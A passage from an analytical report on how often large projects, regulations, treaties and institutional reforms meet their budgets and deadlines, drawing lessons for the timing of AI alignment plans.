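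The choice of baseline causes more problems, because it can hide an overrun. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) splits each project into two phases. Between the decision to build and the start of construction, estimated costs rose by 19.7% on average. During construction, costs came in 4.5% below the estimate made at its start. Measuring only from the start of construction would miss the earlier increase and make it look as if Dutch planners had slightly overestimated costs.

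Managers often prefer to measure overruns from a later budget. In *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013), Flyvbjerg and his co-authors describe a complaint from the company in charge of two Danish sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links. The company wanted them to measure overruns from a budget drawn up after politicians had approved design changes and the company had taken over. They replied that the accepted international standard is to use the estimate at the decision to build. The managers have a point if the purpose is to judge their performance. But the public chose the crossings on the basis of the first estimate, and we need to compare that estimate with the final cost to learn how far to trust similar estimates for future projects.

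Locatelli describes Peter Love's focus on changes in scope, which suggests a related objection. If a city approves a four-lane bridge and later asks for six lanes, the final cost is for a different bridge from the one it approved. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* goes further and says that a project with a large overrun has almost always changed somewhat since its first cost estimate.

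Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that planners know scope changes, bad ground and rising prices are common but keep underestimating them. If plans usually grow, a forecast should allow for growth. AI safety requirements seem likely to grow too, as researchers discover new ways for systems to fail. A component delayed by this added work still counts as late, even if the work was necessary.

In IT, people often quote much worse figures from the Chaos Report by the Standish Group, a research firm. *Double Whammy* (2013), a review of the evidence on IT projects, calls the report "infamous" and cites other results alongside it. A group of ten studies found cost overruns of 33–34% and schedule overruns of 22%. A survey of people who work on software suggested that overruns of 7% were a reasonable expectation in two out of three projects, although according to the review, the survey encouraged optimistic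 answers. Results for delay vary just as much. The 2022 IT study cites one company whose 106 software projects took twice as long as planned on average, and a study of 72 projects across 23 organisations where the average delay was 22%. Because the results vary so much, any single failure rate for IT needs a description of whose projects it covers and what counted as failure.

### Counting unfinished projects

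Official reports pose another problem because they often cover unfinished projects. India's government, for example, publishes a monthly report on its large infrastructure projects. According to The Pioneer's *Govt infrastructure projects see cost overrun of Rs 3.4 lakh crore* (2026), the 1,775 projects under way in July 2026 had a combined original cost of 33.7 trillion rupees and a revised cost of 37.1 trillion, an overrun of 10%.

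India's 10% overrun is far below most of the averages in the table, but many of the projects were far from finished. The government had spent only 52% of the revised cost, and only 38% of the projects were more than 80% built. Suppose ten projects of equal size will all end up 20% over budget. If five have already raised their cost estimates to reflect this and five are so new that they still use their original budgets, the total shows an overrun of 10%. India's 10% likewise includes only the overruns that ministries have acknowledged so far. The final figure will probably be higher, but nobody can work out how much higher from the totals alone.

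A list of ongoing projects can also overstate how often projects run late, because late projects stay on the list longer. A project planned for three years that takes six appears in twice as many annual reports as one that finishes on time. A government could measure its on-time rate more accurately by following all the projects it approved in a given year until each was finished or cancelled.

Most components of an alignment plan also won't yet have missed their dates in the first few years, so a progress report that shows everything on schedule will be weak evidence that the plan will be ready.

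### Modular and one-off projects

Five types of project in Flyvbjerg's database don't have fat tails: solar power, wind power, fossil-fuel power stations, electricity transmission and roads. He thinks they do well because they are modular, or built from many copies of the same part. He made the same case for wind and solar in an interview for Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*.

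Repetition helps because a crew that has installed a thousand solar panels has had a thousand chances to find a faster method, and a mistake in one panel is cheap to fix. Factories can make the parts indoors, where weather doesn't delay the work. A solar farm can also start producing electricity before every panel is in place, so a delay to the last tenth of the panels holds up only a tenth of the output. By contrast, a nuclear plant produces nothing until it is complete. Its builders have usually built few others, often to different designs, and can't safely run an unfinished version to find faults.

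Japan's Monju reactor shows how badly a one-off project can go. Construction began in 1986 and finished in 1995, but a fire soon shut the plant. Officials postponed the restart several times, then halted it in 2013 after inspections found maintenance flaws in about 14,000 components. The government permanently closed Monju in 2016, after the Fukushima disaster had turned the public against nuclear power. Flyvbjerg uses the case to argue that long projects are riskier partly because there is more time for an outside shock to occur.

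Besides being less modular than solar farms, nuclear plants are bigger and must meet much stricter safety rules. Sovacool and Ryu found that overruns grew sharply in projects above about 1,560 megawatts. After 1976, experience reduced overruns in solar and wind, but nuclear designs and safety requirements became more complex faster than builders learned. Repetition may therefore help less when requirements keep changing, as they probably would for AI safety.

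*Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net zero* examines the effort to build many interdependent clean-energy projects at unprecedented speed. Experienced practitioners told its researchers that aggressive, time-limited incentives could lead to less accurate estimates and more delays. An alignment plan with several interdependent components, drawn up in a hurry, would face similar pressures.

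Some parts of alignment plans look more modular than others. Developers can run the same safety tests on each new model and improve them as they go, and if a test for one kind of danger is late, the others are still useful. A treaty between two rival powers to halt AI development seems less modular, like a reactor, because negotiators can't practise on a small one and it does little until both sides have signed.

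People are also too quick to decide that their project has no precedent. For *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun 5 percentage points higher. The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects that scored 7 or more, and found one for each, in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a 10 to the first installation in the Czech Republic of a standard warehouse package that the company had already installed at nearly 1,000 other sites.

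The study concludes that believing a project is unique makes it go worse, because managers who think they have nothing to learn don't look for lessons. The evidence for this is a correlation, and some projects may have seemed unique because they were harder in ways the study didn't measure. A sample of 59 company IT projects also can't show that every project has a precedent. The study still supports a useful approach, which is to break a project that has no close match into parts that do. For example, no government has negotiated a treaty to halt AI development, but governments have passed many laws with deadlines and hired many inspectors.

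## How often laws and regulations meet their deadlines

Passing a law is only the first stage of the legal part of an alignment plan. Legislatures usually leave the details to agencies, and a law may change little until an agency has written the rules and started to enforce them. US federal agencies miss about half of the deadlines Congress sets for these rules, and they have done worse when Congress ordered many new and complicated rules at once.

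### From a statute to a binding rule

In the US, Congress passes a statute that orders or permits an agency to write rules. The agency's staff draft a proposal, and the White House reviews it if it is important enough. The agency then publishes the proposal for public comment, considers the comments and issues a final rule, which is as binding as a statute. Opponents can ask a court to suspend the rule or strike it down. If it survives, companies still need time to comply, and inspectors have to check that they do.

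Much of the delay comes before the public sees a proposal. Yackee and Yackee, in *From Legislation to Regulation*, studied laws that gave the Interior Department new powers to regulate between 1947 and 1987. When one of these laws led to a proposal, the median wait was 19 months. Atherley, in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, cites research showing that agencies take another 500 to 600 days, on average, to turn a proposal into a final rule. The two waits add up to about three years, although the figures come from different samples. Atherley also found that Congress often demands action within two years, so many of its deadlines were probably unrealistic.

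White House review can add to the delay. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) describes a set of food-safety rules that White House staff had 120 days to approve or reject. The staff kept the rules for a year and removed some of the testing and monitoring requirements. The Food and Drug Administration proposed the weakened rules in January 2013, exactly a year after the statutory deadline. It had missed other deadlines in the same law, and that April a judge ordered it to propose new ones.

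### How often US agencies are on time

The broadest count is Atherley's study, published in 2015 by the R Street Institute, a think tank. He used the government's published agenda of regulations to find 2,684 deadlines between 1995 and 2014 with records clear enough to show whether the agency had acted in time. Agencies met 47.4% of these deadlines.

The true rate could be higher or lower. Atherley had to leave out more than 1,600 deadlines, mostly because the records were missing or unclear. He was also generous to the agencies, counting temporary rules as final and, when a record gave only the month, assuming the agency acted on the 1st and the deadline was the 15th.

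Agencies met more than 70% of their deadlines in 2000 but less than 35% in 2011, when they were writing rules for two major reforms, the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking. They had about as many deadlines in both years (188 in 2000 and 180 in 2011), so the number of deadlines doesn't explain the drop. Atherley points to how new and complex the later rules were and how ambitious their deadlines were. A law to control advanced AI would probably require rules more like those of 2011.

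Agencies did much better with deadlines set by courts, meeting nearly 80% of the just under 600 they faced. Part of the gap arises because more than 500 of these deadlines fell to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Interior Department, which also had the best records on deadlines set by Congress. The EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines from Congress and almost 90% of its court deadlines, a gap of about 25 percentage points, compared with about 32 for all agencies.

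Courts also tend to set their dates late in the process, sometimes with the agency's agreement. In July 1993, a union and the campaign group Public Citizen asked the workplace safety regulator to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. They sued over the delay in 1997 and lost. A second lawsuit succeeded in 2002, and the two sides agreed on a timetable ending in February 2006, which the regulator met. This counts as a success in the statistics, although workers waited more than twelve years after the original request.

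Going to court is also slow and uncertain. According to Open Casebook, lawsuits over unreasonable delay are very hard to win unless the statute sets a specific deadline for a particular action. Atherley adds that sometimes nobody has the legal right to sue, because Congress may be the only party the delay has harmed.

### Rules that agencies never write

Yackee and Yackee found that 160 of the 390 laws in their study (41%) led to at least one final rule. Most of the laws permitted the department to regulate but didn't require it to, so the other 59% isn't a failure rate. Of the 72 laws that required it to regulate, 63% produced a rule, compared with 36% of the rest.

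Some of the missing rules may only have been delayed, since the researchers stopped looking for new proposals in 1990. They therefore looked separately at laws from 1980 or earlier, which gave the department at least ten years to propose a rule. The share of orders that led to a rule rose only to 67%. The study covers one department several decades ago, but it suggests that even a direct order from Congress can go unfulfilled for a long time. The study's measure of success is also lenient, because a law that required five rules would count as a success if the department wrote one.

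The department left some of Congress's orders unfulfilled for 20 years or more while it kept issuing optional rules, so a lack of staff or money may not fully explain the delays. Yackee and Yackee suggest that officials may have disagreed with the policy, or that a later Congress no longer wanted it. Either could happen to an AI law if the government changed before the rules were ready.

### What deadlines change

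Gersen and O'Connell (2008) found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that deadlines generally make agencies act only modestly faster. Agencies with a deadline are more likely to issue temporary rules without the usual public comment, and many courts excuse them for skipping required steps. Deadlines also draw staff away from work that has no deadline. If one agency is responsible for several parts of an alignment plan, a deadline for one part could therefore delay the others.

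Yackee and Yackee estimate that a deadline raises the chance of a final rule from 39% to 60% when other features of the law are the same. The evidence is weak, because only 27 of their 390 laws had deadlines and the effect wasn't statistically significant in their simplest model. They also mention a stronger tool, the "hammer", a default rule that takes effect if the agency is late, but none of the 390 laws had one.

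A rule that misses its deadline may still be finished before the law takes effect. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The act gave regulators a year to write the rules and was due to take effect in January 2027. PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* (2026) reported that banking regulators were still working on them in August 2026. One regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued its final rule that October, about three months after the deadline and about three months before the act was due to take effect, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). It left rules on money laundering and sanctions for later.

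### The Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis, required several agencies to rewrite the rules for banks and markets together. The law firm Davis Polk counted nearly 400 required rules, about 280 of them with deadlines, and tracked how many were final. The table uses Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), the *Three-Year* (2013) and *Four-Year* (2014) editions, and its progress reports from October 2015 and July 2016. The 2011 figures are from ThinkAdvisor's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report on Law's Key Elements* (2012), which also drew on Davis Polk's work.

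| Date of count | Deadlines passed | Rules final by then | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 51 | 25.5% |
| July 2012 | 221 | 85 | 38.5% |
| July 2013 | 279 | 107 | 38.4% |
| July 2014 | 280 | 153 | 54.6% |
| October 2015 | 271 | 193 | 71.2% |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 | 77.5% |

Davis Polk says the rules in the third column "met" their deadlines, but many were late. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) quotes the firm's definition of a missed deadline as one where the rule was due but not yet final on the date of the report. A rule due in July 2011 that regulators finished in 2014 would count as missed in the first three rows and as met in later rows. The last column therefore shows how much of the overdue work regulators had completed, and the on-time rate must be lower than 77.5%.

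The best clue to how often Dodd-Frank rules arrived on time comes from the law's first anniversary. Shortly beforehand, Davis Polk projected that regulators would have missed 131 deadlines by the anniversary, 105 of them in the final three weeks. HuffPost's *Dodd-Frank One Year Later* reports that the firm projected regulators had completed less than 20% of the 163 rules due in the first year. Since most of the missed deadlines had only just passed, probably less than 20% of those rules arrived on time.

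The share barely changed between July 2012 and July 2013 because regulators finished 22 more of these rules while 58 more deadlines passed. beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013) reports that the firm counted 172 overdue rules in July 2013, including 64 that regulators hadn't even proposed. Three years later, 61 were still not final and 32 had no proposal.

These percentages depend on what counts as a required rule. The firm's total number of deadlines fell from 280 in 2014 to 271 in 2015. *Accountability in Executive Pay*, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) speech, counts 330 provisions about rules in the act, only 148 of them mandatory.

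One of the mandatory rules, due in April 2011, would limit bonuses that encourage bankers to take reckless risks. The agencies that must jointly issue it published a proposal in 2016 but never finished it. According to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Waiting for the Fed Banker Incentive Compensation Rulemaking*, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, told a House committee in September 2024 that the Federal Reserve wasn't ready to proceed. A year later, the government had moved the rule to its list of long-term projects, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). When several agencies must agree, any one of them can delay a rule, and a safety standard that two governments had to approve jointly could be delayed in the same way.

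### REAL ID

Some laws set a date for work that other people must do and pay for. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set security standards for driving licences, which Americans also use as identification at airports. After a certain date, federal officials would stop accepting licences that didn't meet the standards. But the states issue the licences, so the date depended on 50 state governments changing their systems and finding the money. In 2007 the federal government estimated that the changes would cost the states $11 billion, according to NPR's *What you need to know as the May 7 Real ID deadline* (2025). Rowe puts federal funding at nearly $263 million, or about 2% of the estimated cost.

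The REAL ID Act's first deadline was 11 May 2008, but the Department of Homeland Security published the rule telling states what to do only in January 2008, less than four months earlier, according to the Transportation Security Administration's *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025). No state complied in time, and all 50 got extensions, according to Racket News' *Timeline*. Fox News' *Real ID deadline nears, lawmakers warn of privacy concerns* reports that by 2009 at least 25 states had passed laws opposing the act because of its cost, worries about privacy and objections to federal control.

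In 2020, the last of the states met the standards for issuing licences. Airport checks began in May 2025, after further extensions that were partly due to the COVID-19 pandemic. Work scheduled to take three years had taken twenty, an overrun of 567%.

Even then, many people didn't have the new licences. In January 2024 only 56% of the licences and identity cards in circulation met the standard, and the share was rising by about half a percentage point a month. The week before the checks began, officials in Maine asked for another delay because only about a quarter of the state's licences complied (Kaste, 2025). The government had already allowed federal agencies to phase in enforcement until May 2027.

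Homeland Security thought its earlier extensions were part of the problem. People had seen the date move so often that they expected it to move again and felt no urgency about getting a new card. If a government keeps postponing an AI safety requirement, developers could also stop believing the deadline and see little reason to spend money preparing for it.

### Automatic braking on US railways

After several train accidents, Congress passed a law in 2008 requiring railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015. This technology automatically slows or stops a train that the crew isn't driving safely. In August 2015, the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in its *Positive Train Control Status Report* that most railways would miss the deadline. GAO's *Positive Train Control* found that 20 of the 29 railways it reviewed expected to be one to five years late and three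 couldn't give a completion date.

Some of the causes were outside any one railway's control. Inside GNSS's *Positive Train Control Postponed* reports that railways told GAO the permit process had stopped installation for a year. GAO also explains that each railway's system had to work with the others because trains run on track that other companies own. Five railways expected to have their own track ready by the deadline, but some of their trains might still have been unable to use the system because a neighbouring railway was late.

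Railway Age's *GAO report confirms need for PTC deadline extension* reports that the industry said the date had never been realistic. The companies had a reason to say this because they were paying for most of the work, but GAO's evidence at least partly supports them. By October 2015, according to a U.S. Senate hearing, there were reports that no railway could meet the original date and that many were considering halting services. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 that month. It could have enforced the original date only by accepting serious disruption to passengers and freight.

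This time the law allowed up to two more years, but only for railways that met certain conditions. GAO reports that in February 2020 officials still considered eight railways at risk of missing the final date. The railways had the system running on all the required track by late December 2020. They took about twelve years instead of seven, an overrun of roughly 70%.

The conditions may have helped, because a railway had to show progress to get more time, whereas every state got the first REAL ID extension automatically. But the comparison is weak evidence for this, because Congress required only about 40 railways to act, while REAL ID needed the cooperation of 50 state governments and then hundreds of millions of people.

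### European directives

The European Union often passes laws as directives. A directive sets a goal and a deadline, often two years away, for each member country to write that goal into its own law, which is called transposition. EU regulations, such as the AI Act, apply directly and don't need to be transposed.

The European Commission tracks the "transposition deficit", the share of single-market directives past their deadline that EU countries haven't fully transposed. The average fell from above 6% in 1997 to around 1% in most recent years. This figure has the same limitation as the Dodd-Frank counts, because a directive stops counting toward a country's deficit once the country transposes it, even if it does so a year late. The total also includes many old directives that every country transposed long ago, which lowers the percentage.

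For example, suppose 1,000 directives are in force, 20 new ones fall due each year, and a country is a year late with half of the new ones. It will have about 10 overdue at any time, so its deficit will be 1% even though its on-time rate is only 50%.

The on-time rate for a single directive can be much lower than that. EU countries had until October 2024 to transpose NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, into national law. The next month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to report that they had fully done so. NIS2 may be an unusually bad case, but a plan that needed all 27 countries to act by the deadline would have failed.

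### Nuclear arms treaties

A treaty usually has no legal force until governments ratify it, so it takes longer to complete than its signing date suggests. The main treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons are among the closest precedents for a US-China agreement on AI.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Time from start of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | 1972 | About 3 years |
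| SALT II | 1979 | Never | – |
| INF | 1987 | 1988 | About 6½ years |
| START I | 1991 | 1994 | About 12½ years |
| START II | 1993 | Never | – |
| SORT | 2002 | 2003 | About 1½ years |
| New START | 2010 | 2011 | Under 2 years |

Three of the seven treaties were in force within five years of the start of talks, and four within ten. These figures aren't on-time rates, because most of the talks had no deadline. They also leave out proposals that never led to a signed treaty.

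The United States and Russia wanted New START to replace START I when that treaty expired in December 2009. They signed it four months late, and it entered into force ten months after that. In the meantime, neither country could inspect the other's nuclear forces under either treaty.

The two slowest treaties to enter into force, INF and START I, were also the ones that introduced extensive inspections inside each other's territory. SALT I relied on satellites and similar methods, SORT had no inspection system of its own, and New START could build on the one from START I. The collapse of the Soviet Union also delayed START I, because it left Soviet nuclear weapons in four countries instead of one. Even so, a treaty that needed a new way to inspect AI data centres would probably take longer to enter into force than the quickest treaties in the table.

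## Institutional reforms and partial implementation

Once a law or treaty is in force, somebody still has to build the organisation that will carry it out. Such a reform has three levels of delivery:

1. The formal step: a government passes the law, signs the agreement or creates the office.
2. Operation: the new arrangement works from day to day, with staff doing the job and people using the service.
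3. The intended effect: the problem that prompted the reform gets smaller.

For an AI safety inspectorate, the first level would be a statute creating it, the second would be inspectors who regularly examine new models, and the third would be fewer dangerous models in use.

Each level normally depends on the one before, so fewer reforms will have reached the third level by a given date than the first. Companies sometimes change their behaviour before an expected law is passed. Even so, a count of laws passed will usually overstate how many reforms are working. Some of the best recent evidence on the size of this gap comes from the European Union.

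### The EU's recovery fund

In February 2021 the EU created the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a fund of about €650 billion to help its economies recover from the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of the 27 member countries wrote a plan of reforms and investments. The plans contained milestones, such as a law entering into force, and numerical targets, such as the number of homes renovated. Countries had to complete all of them by 31 August 2026.

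Apart from an advance, the European Commission, the EU's executive, pays a country only when it has completed a batch of milestones and targets, rather than reimbursing what it spends. The country sends a payment request with evidence, and the Commission checks each item and can withhold part of the money if any are unmet. In October 2025, for example, the Commission approved only €439 million of a €653 million request from Bulgaria because the country hadn't finished reforming its anti-corruption commission (De Lemos, Loi and colleagues, 2026, *Recovery and Resilience Dialogue with the European Commission*, a briefing for the European Parliament).

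The European Court of Auditors' *RRF support for an improved business environment* (2025) records how far each of 25 reforms in Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Spain had progressed by April 2025. All were due by June 2024.

| Stage | Reforms | Share of the 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported complete by the planned date | 7 | 28% |
| All formal steps complete by April 2025 | 17 | 68% |
| At least limited results by April 2025 | 13 | 52% |
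| Significant results by April 2025 | 5 | 20% |

The last three rows correspond roughly to the three levels. The formal step was usually adopting a law. "Limited" results fell well below the reform's main objective, but they show that somebody was using the new arrangement. "Significant" results were at least broadly in line with the objective. About three-quarters of the reforms that had taken all their formal steps showed some results, and 5 of those 13 showed significant ones. The auditors attributed the delays to political disagreement, administrative difficulties and technical complications.

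In Austria, a law to ease investment in young companies took effect in 2023, 18 months late, after long political negotiations. When the auditors checked, nobody had set up the kind of investment company it allowed. Cyprus approved an action plan in August 2023 to encourage small firms to merge, but more than a year later it still had none of the promised grant schemes. Bulgaria did much better with a reform that cut radio frequency fees and assigned frequencies to operators. Its 5G coverage rose from zero in 2020 to 67% in 2023.

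The 20% will probably rise, because most of the reforms with weak results had been complete for only a year or two. Four of the 17 count as having no results because the governments couldn't provide evidence of any, and some weren't collecting it. The auditors also chose the four countries partly because they had many reforms of this type, and even a random sample of only 25 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 48% for the on-time rate.

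The results look somewhat better by a different measure of effect. The EU had made 15 recommendations to these four countries about conditions for business. Between 2021 and 2024 the Commission raised its assessment of progress on nine of them, and it partly credited the fund's reforms for six.

### The Commission's reply

The European Commission doesn't accept that a reform has failed just because it missed the date in a country's plan. In its reply to a later audit, on energy efficiency in homes, the Commission (2026) repeated its answer to the 2025 report, that the only legal deadline was 31 August 2026. It said earlier dates did not determine whether a country could still complete a milestone in time. It also pointed to the war in Ukraine, high inflation and supply shortages, which nobody had planned for in 2021.

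Austria's record supports the Commission on this point. None of its five reforms in the audit was on time, and four were more than a year late. But Austria had completed all five by April 2025, and by September 2026 it had fulfilled all 166 milestones and targets in its plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU okays Austria’s €306 million final payout, closing post-pandemic plan* (2026). The dates in the plan were soft deadlines, set well before the hard one. An alignment plan with two years of slack could still finish in time despite similar delays.

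The Commission's other argument concerns results. Under EU law, milestones and targets had to measure progress in carrying out a reform, and the Commission's guidance told governments to choose ones within their own control. A finance ministry can make sure that a bill reaches parliament, but it can't make investors use the new law, so withholding money when they don't would be harsh. But a country can then complete 100% of its plan without showing that the reforms worked. The European Court of Auditors' *RRF traceability and transparency* (2026) adds that milestones and targets don't always show whether a measure is complete.

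Some targets did measure effects. Italy's final payment request included shortening civil and commercial court cases by 50% and criminal cases by more than 30%, compared with 2019. The Brussels Times' *Italy completes €194b post-pandemic recovery plan, achieving all EU targets* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the request in full. Governments can therefore agree to be paid for effects, at least where they run the service themselves and already keep the statistics.

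### Changing the plans to meet the deadline

At the end of May 2025, 15 months before the deadline, the Commission had confirmed about 31% of all milestones and targets as fulfilled. Countries said they had completed another 21%. The European Parliament called for 18 more months for projects that were well advanced. The Commission kept the deadline and asked governments to change their plans instead.

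In *NextGenerationEU* (2025), the European Commission advised reviewing every plan as soon as possible. According to De Lemos and colleagues, governments could drop intermediate steps and minor reforms, remove measures they could no longer carry out, and reword the rest to cover "essential elements only". They could also split a project, counting the part finished by August 2026 towards the plan and paying for the remainder from other funds.

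By the end of January 2026, 24 countries had revised their plans. De Lemos and colleagues give the number of amended measures as 2,344 in one place and 2,496 in another, and say it exceeds the total for all earlier years. Eight countries also gave up some of the loans they were entitled to.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones and targets, all countries | About 7,000 (May 2025) | 5,981 (October 2026) |
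| Size of the fund | €651 billion | €573 billion |
| Spain's allocation as a share of its GDP | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Share of Spain's allocation already paid | 44% | 70% |

The 7,000 is an estimate based on *Questions and answers on the implementation of NextGenerationEU* (June 2025), in which the Commission said that the 2,218 milestones and targets fulfilled by then were "more than 31%" of the total. The later figure comes from The Brussels Times' *EU pandemic recovery facility hits €450 billion milestone* (2026), which reported 4,082 fulfilled and 1,899 under assessment, or 5,981 altogether. About 1,000 items, or one in seven, had disappeared from the plans between the two reports.

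A government can cut milestones without promising less reform, for example by deleting "publish a draft law" and keeping "the law enters into force". It can also weaken a milestone by rewording it, which leaves the count unchanged. The reasons governments gave don't show how much of the change was substantial. The share of amendments meant to reduce the administrative burden rose from 15% before June 2025 to 57% afterwards, while the share that governments put down to a measure being partly or wholly unachievable fell from 46% to 22%. De Lemos and colleagues complain that most of the EU's decisions approving the changes don't explain what the simplification involved, so outsiders can't judge its effect on the projects.

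When Spain reduced its EU loans, its allocation shrank, so the share it had received rose by 26 percentage points without any new payment. Spain may have had a good reason to borrow less, since by 2025 it could borrow almost as cheaply on its own. Romania's case is less ambiguous, because it cut its loans by about half and said that 72 of the 164 measures it changed were partly unachievable.

### The final payment requests

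All 27 EU countries sent their last payment requests by the 30 September 2026 deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU’s €573b recovery fund nears completion as final requests submitted* (2026) reports that 21 of these requests arrived in September and covered 1,539 milestones and targets, about a quarter of the programme's total. The European Commission had paid out €450 billion by October and was assessing requests for another €123 billion, according to its *Recovery and Resilience Facility Annual Report 2026* (2026). The Commission has until 31 December to make the payments.

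Most of the decisions announced so far have been favourable. At the end of January 2026, the Commission had confirmed only half of the milestones and targets for Sweden's investments. Earlier that month, the EU had approved a revised plan that changed 17 measures and removed one. On 31 August the Commission approved Sweden's final request and declared the plan 100% complete, as The Brussels Times' *EU pandemic recovery enters final stretch as clock ticking on payments* (2026) reports. Sweden's progress looked faster than it was partly because the Commission's checks run months behind the work. Estonia also completed its whole plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenlights Estonia's €190m final payout after hitting all reform targets* (2026).

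The Commission accepted 150 of the 153 items in Croatia's last request, and the three exceptions concerned a self-driving taxi service and primary school buildings, according to The Brussels Times' *EU offers €2.67b to Croatia but questions linger over unmet milestones* (2026).

If the Commission also rejects only a few items in the other requests, countries will have completed almost all of the 5,981 items on the final list by the deadline. As a share of the May 2025 list, the figure would be about 85%, and some of the missing items were never very important. This would be a good result compared with the other programmes in the record. It also shows how governments can meet a fixed deadline by promising less, which is the reverse of rebaselining a schedule to give a project more time.

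The money and the deadline seem to have made a difference. Ministry officials in the four audited countries told the auditors that many of the reforms had been under discussion for years, and that the fund was important in getting governments to adopt them when they did.

Governments negotiating an AI treaty against a hard deadline would face similar pressure to cut provisions. They could sign on time by leaving out inspections or by promising to settle the details later, and counting completed milestones wouldn't show whether the treaty could still work.

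A government can also undo a reform after receiving the money. The Commission can respond to such reversals until the end of 2026, but the law creating the fund sets no penalty for later ones. The EU may soon use the same approach on a larger scale. The Commission has proposed a fund of about €865 billion for 2028 to 2034 that would base most payments on milestones and targets. The European Court of Auditors' *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026) warns that this again focuses on progress in implementation rather than results.

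### Universal Credit

The British government did the opposite with Universal Credit, keeping most of the reform but delaying its completion. Universal Credit is a single monthly payment that replaces six benefits for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Parliament passed the law in March 2012. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to begin the national rollout in October 2013 and finish moving everyone to the new system by 2017.

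The formal step was taken promptly, but putting the reform into operation took much longer. Universal Credit did not become available to new claimants nationwide until December 2018. The department later planned to move the last people off the old benefits in March 2026. On that timetable, a rollout planned to take about four years would take more than twelve.

In *Universal Credit* (2013), Britain's National Audit Office traced many of the early problems to the lack of a detailed plan for how the new system would work. The Department for Work and Pensions couldn't explain why it had chosen October 2013 as the starting date. It had also adopted a software development method it had never tried on a project that large, and its staff were reluctant to report bad news. The department stopped to rethink the programme in early 2013, wrote off £34 million of software and built a new system. Later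 delays had other causes, including the pandemic and changes to help people who were struggling while they waited for their first payment.

The Department for Work and Pensions hoped that Universal Credit would bring 200,000 more people into work. In *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018), the National Audit Office concluded that the department would never be able to measure whether it had, because it couldn't separate the reform's effect from other influences on employment. The effect of an AI safety law could be even harder to measure, because if no catastrophe happened, it might be unclear whether the law had prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

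### Reforms that change form without function

The government wanted Universal Credit to work but struggled to build it. By contrast, Matt Andrews, who studies public administration at Harvard, argues in *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development* (2013) that governments in developing countries often adopt reforms as signals to win money or approval from outsiders. A government that needs a loan can pass a modern law on public contracts, which the lender can easily see, while officials go on awarding contracts to the same people as before.

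Andrews and his colleagues Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this "isomorphic mimicry". They took the idea partly from biology, where some harmless snakes are safer because they look like venomous ones. An institution can likewise gain support by looking like one that works.

Some of Andrews's evidence comes from *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (2010), his study of budget reforms in 31 African countries. He found that governments were better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and that they had made more progress in adopting new laws and procedures than in putting them into practice. Reforms had also gone further where a small group of officials could carry them out than where many organisations had to.

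These findings fit his theory but don't establish what the governments intended. A ministry that sincerely wanted to reform but had too few trained accountants would show the same gap between law and practice. The gap matters more for forecasting than its cause. A handful of people can write an AI safety standard, but thousands of engineers, managers and inspectors may have to change how they work before it has much effect.

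*Public Sector Reform* (2008), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, looked at countries that had borrowed from the Bank for public sector reforms between 1999 and 2006. Financial management improved in about two-thirds of the countries that had borrowed to reform it, while the civil service improved in fewer than half of those that had borrowed to reform it. The evaluators couldn't observe the same countries without the loans, so the improvements may also have had other causes.

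The Bank's ratings of individual projects look better. Depending on the year, its evaluators have rated the outcomes of roughly 70% to 85% of completed projects as at least moderately satisfactory. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the civil service, because they also cover roads, schools and many other kinds of projects, and because evaluators judge each project against its own objectives, as agreed by the Bank and the borrower. A project to set up a new audit office can therefore earn a good rating before the office has changed how anyone spends public money.

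Andrews recommends starting with a specific problem that local officials want to solve, trying something small, and adjusting it as they learn. This may well produce institutions that work better, but it is hard to promise that they will be finished by a particular date. An alignment plan with a hard deadline might have to choose between copying an existing institution to meet the deadline and missing it to develop a better one.

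### The claim that 70% of changes fail

In *Do 70 Per Cent of All Organizational Change Initiatives Really Fail?* (2011), Mark Hughes examined five published versions of the claim that 70% of organisational changes fail and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. Consultants and management writers have repeated the claim for decades, and anyone looking for a single base rate for institutional reform will soon come across it.

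One version came from Michael Hammer and James Champy's 1993 book on "re-engineering", a method of redesigning how a company works. They gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50% to 70% of companies that tried it didn't get the dramatic results they wanted. Hammer later objected that people had misused the estimate and that re-engineering had no inherent failure rate. But by 2000 the guess about ambitious uses of one method had become a statistic about change in general, and Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that it was a "brutal fact" that about 70% of all change initiatives fail.

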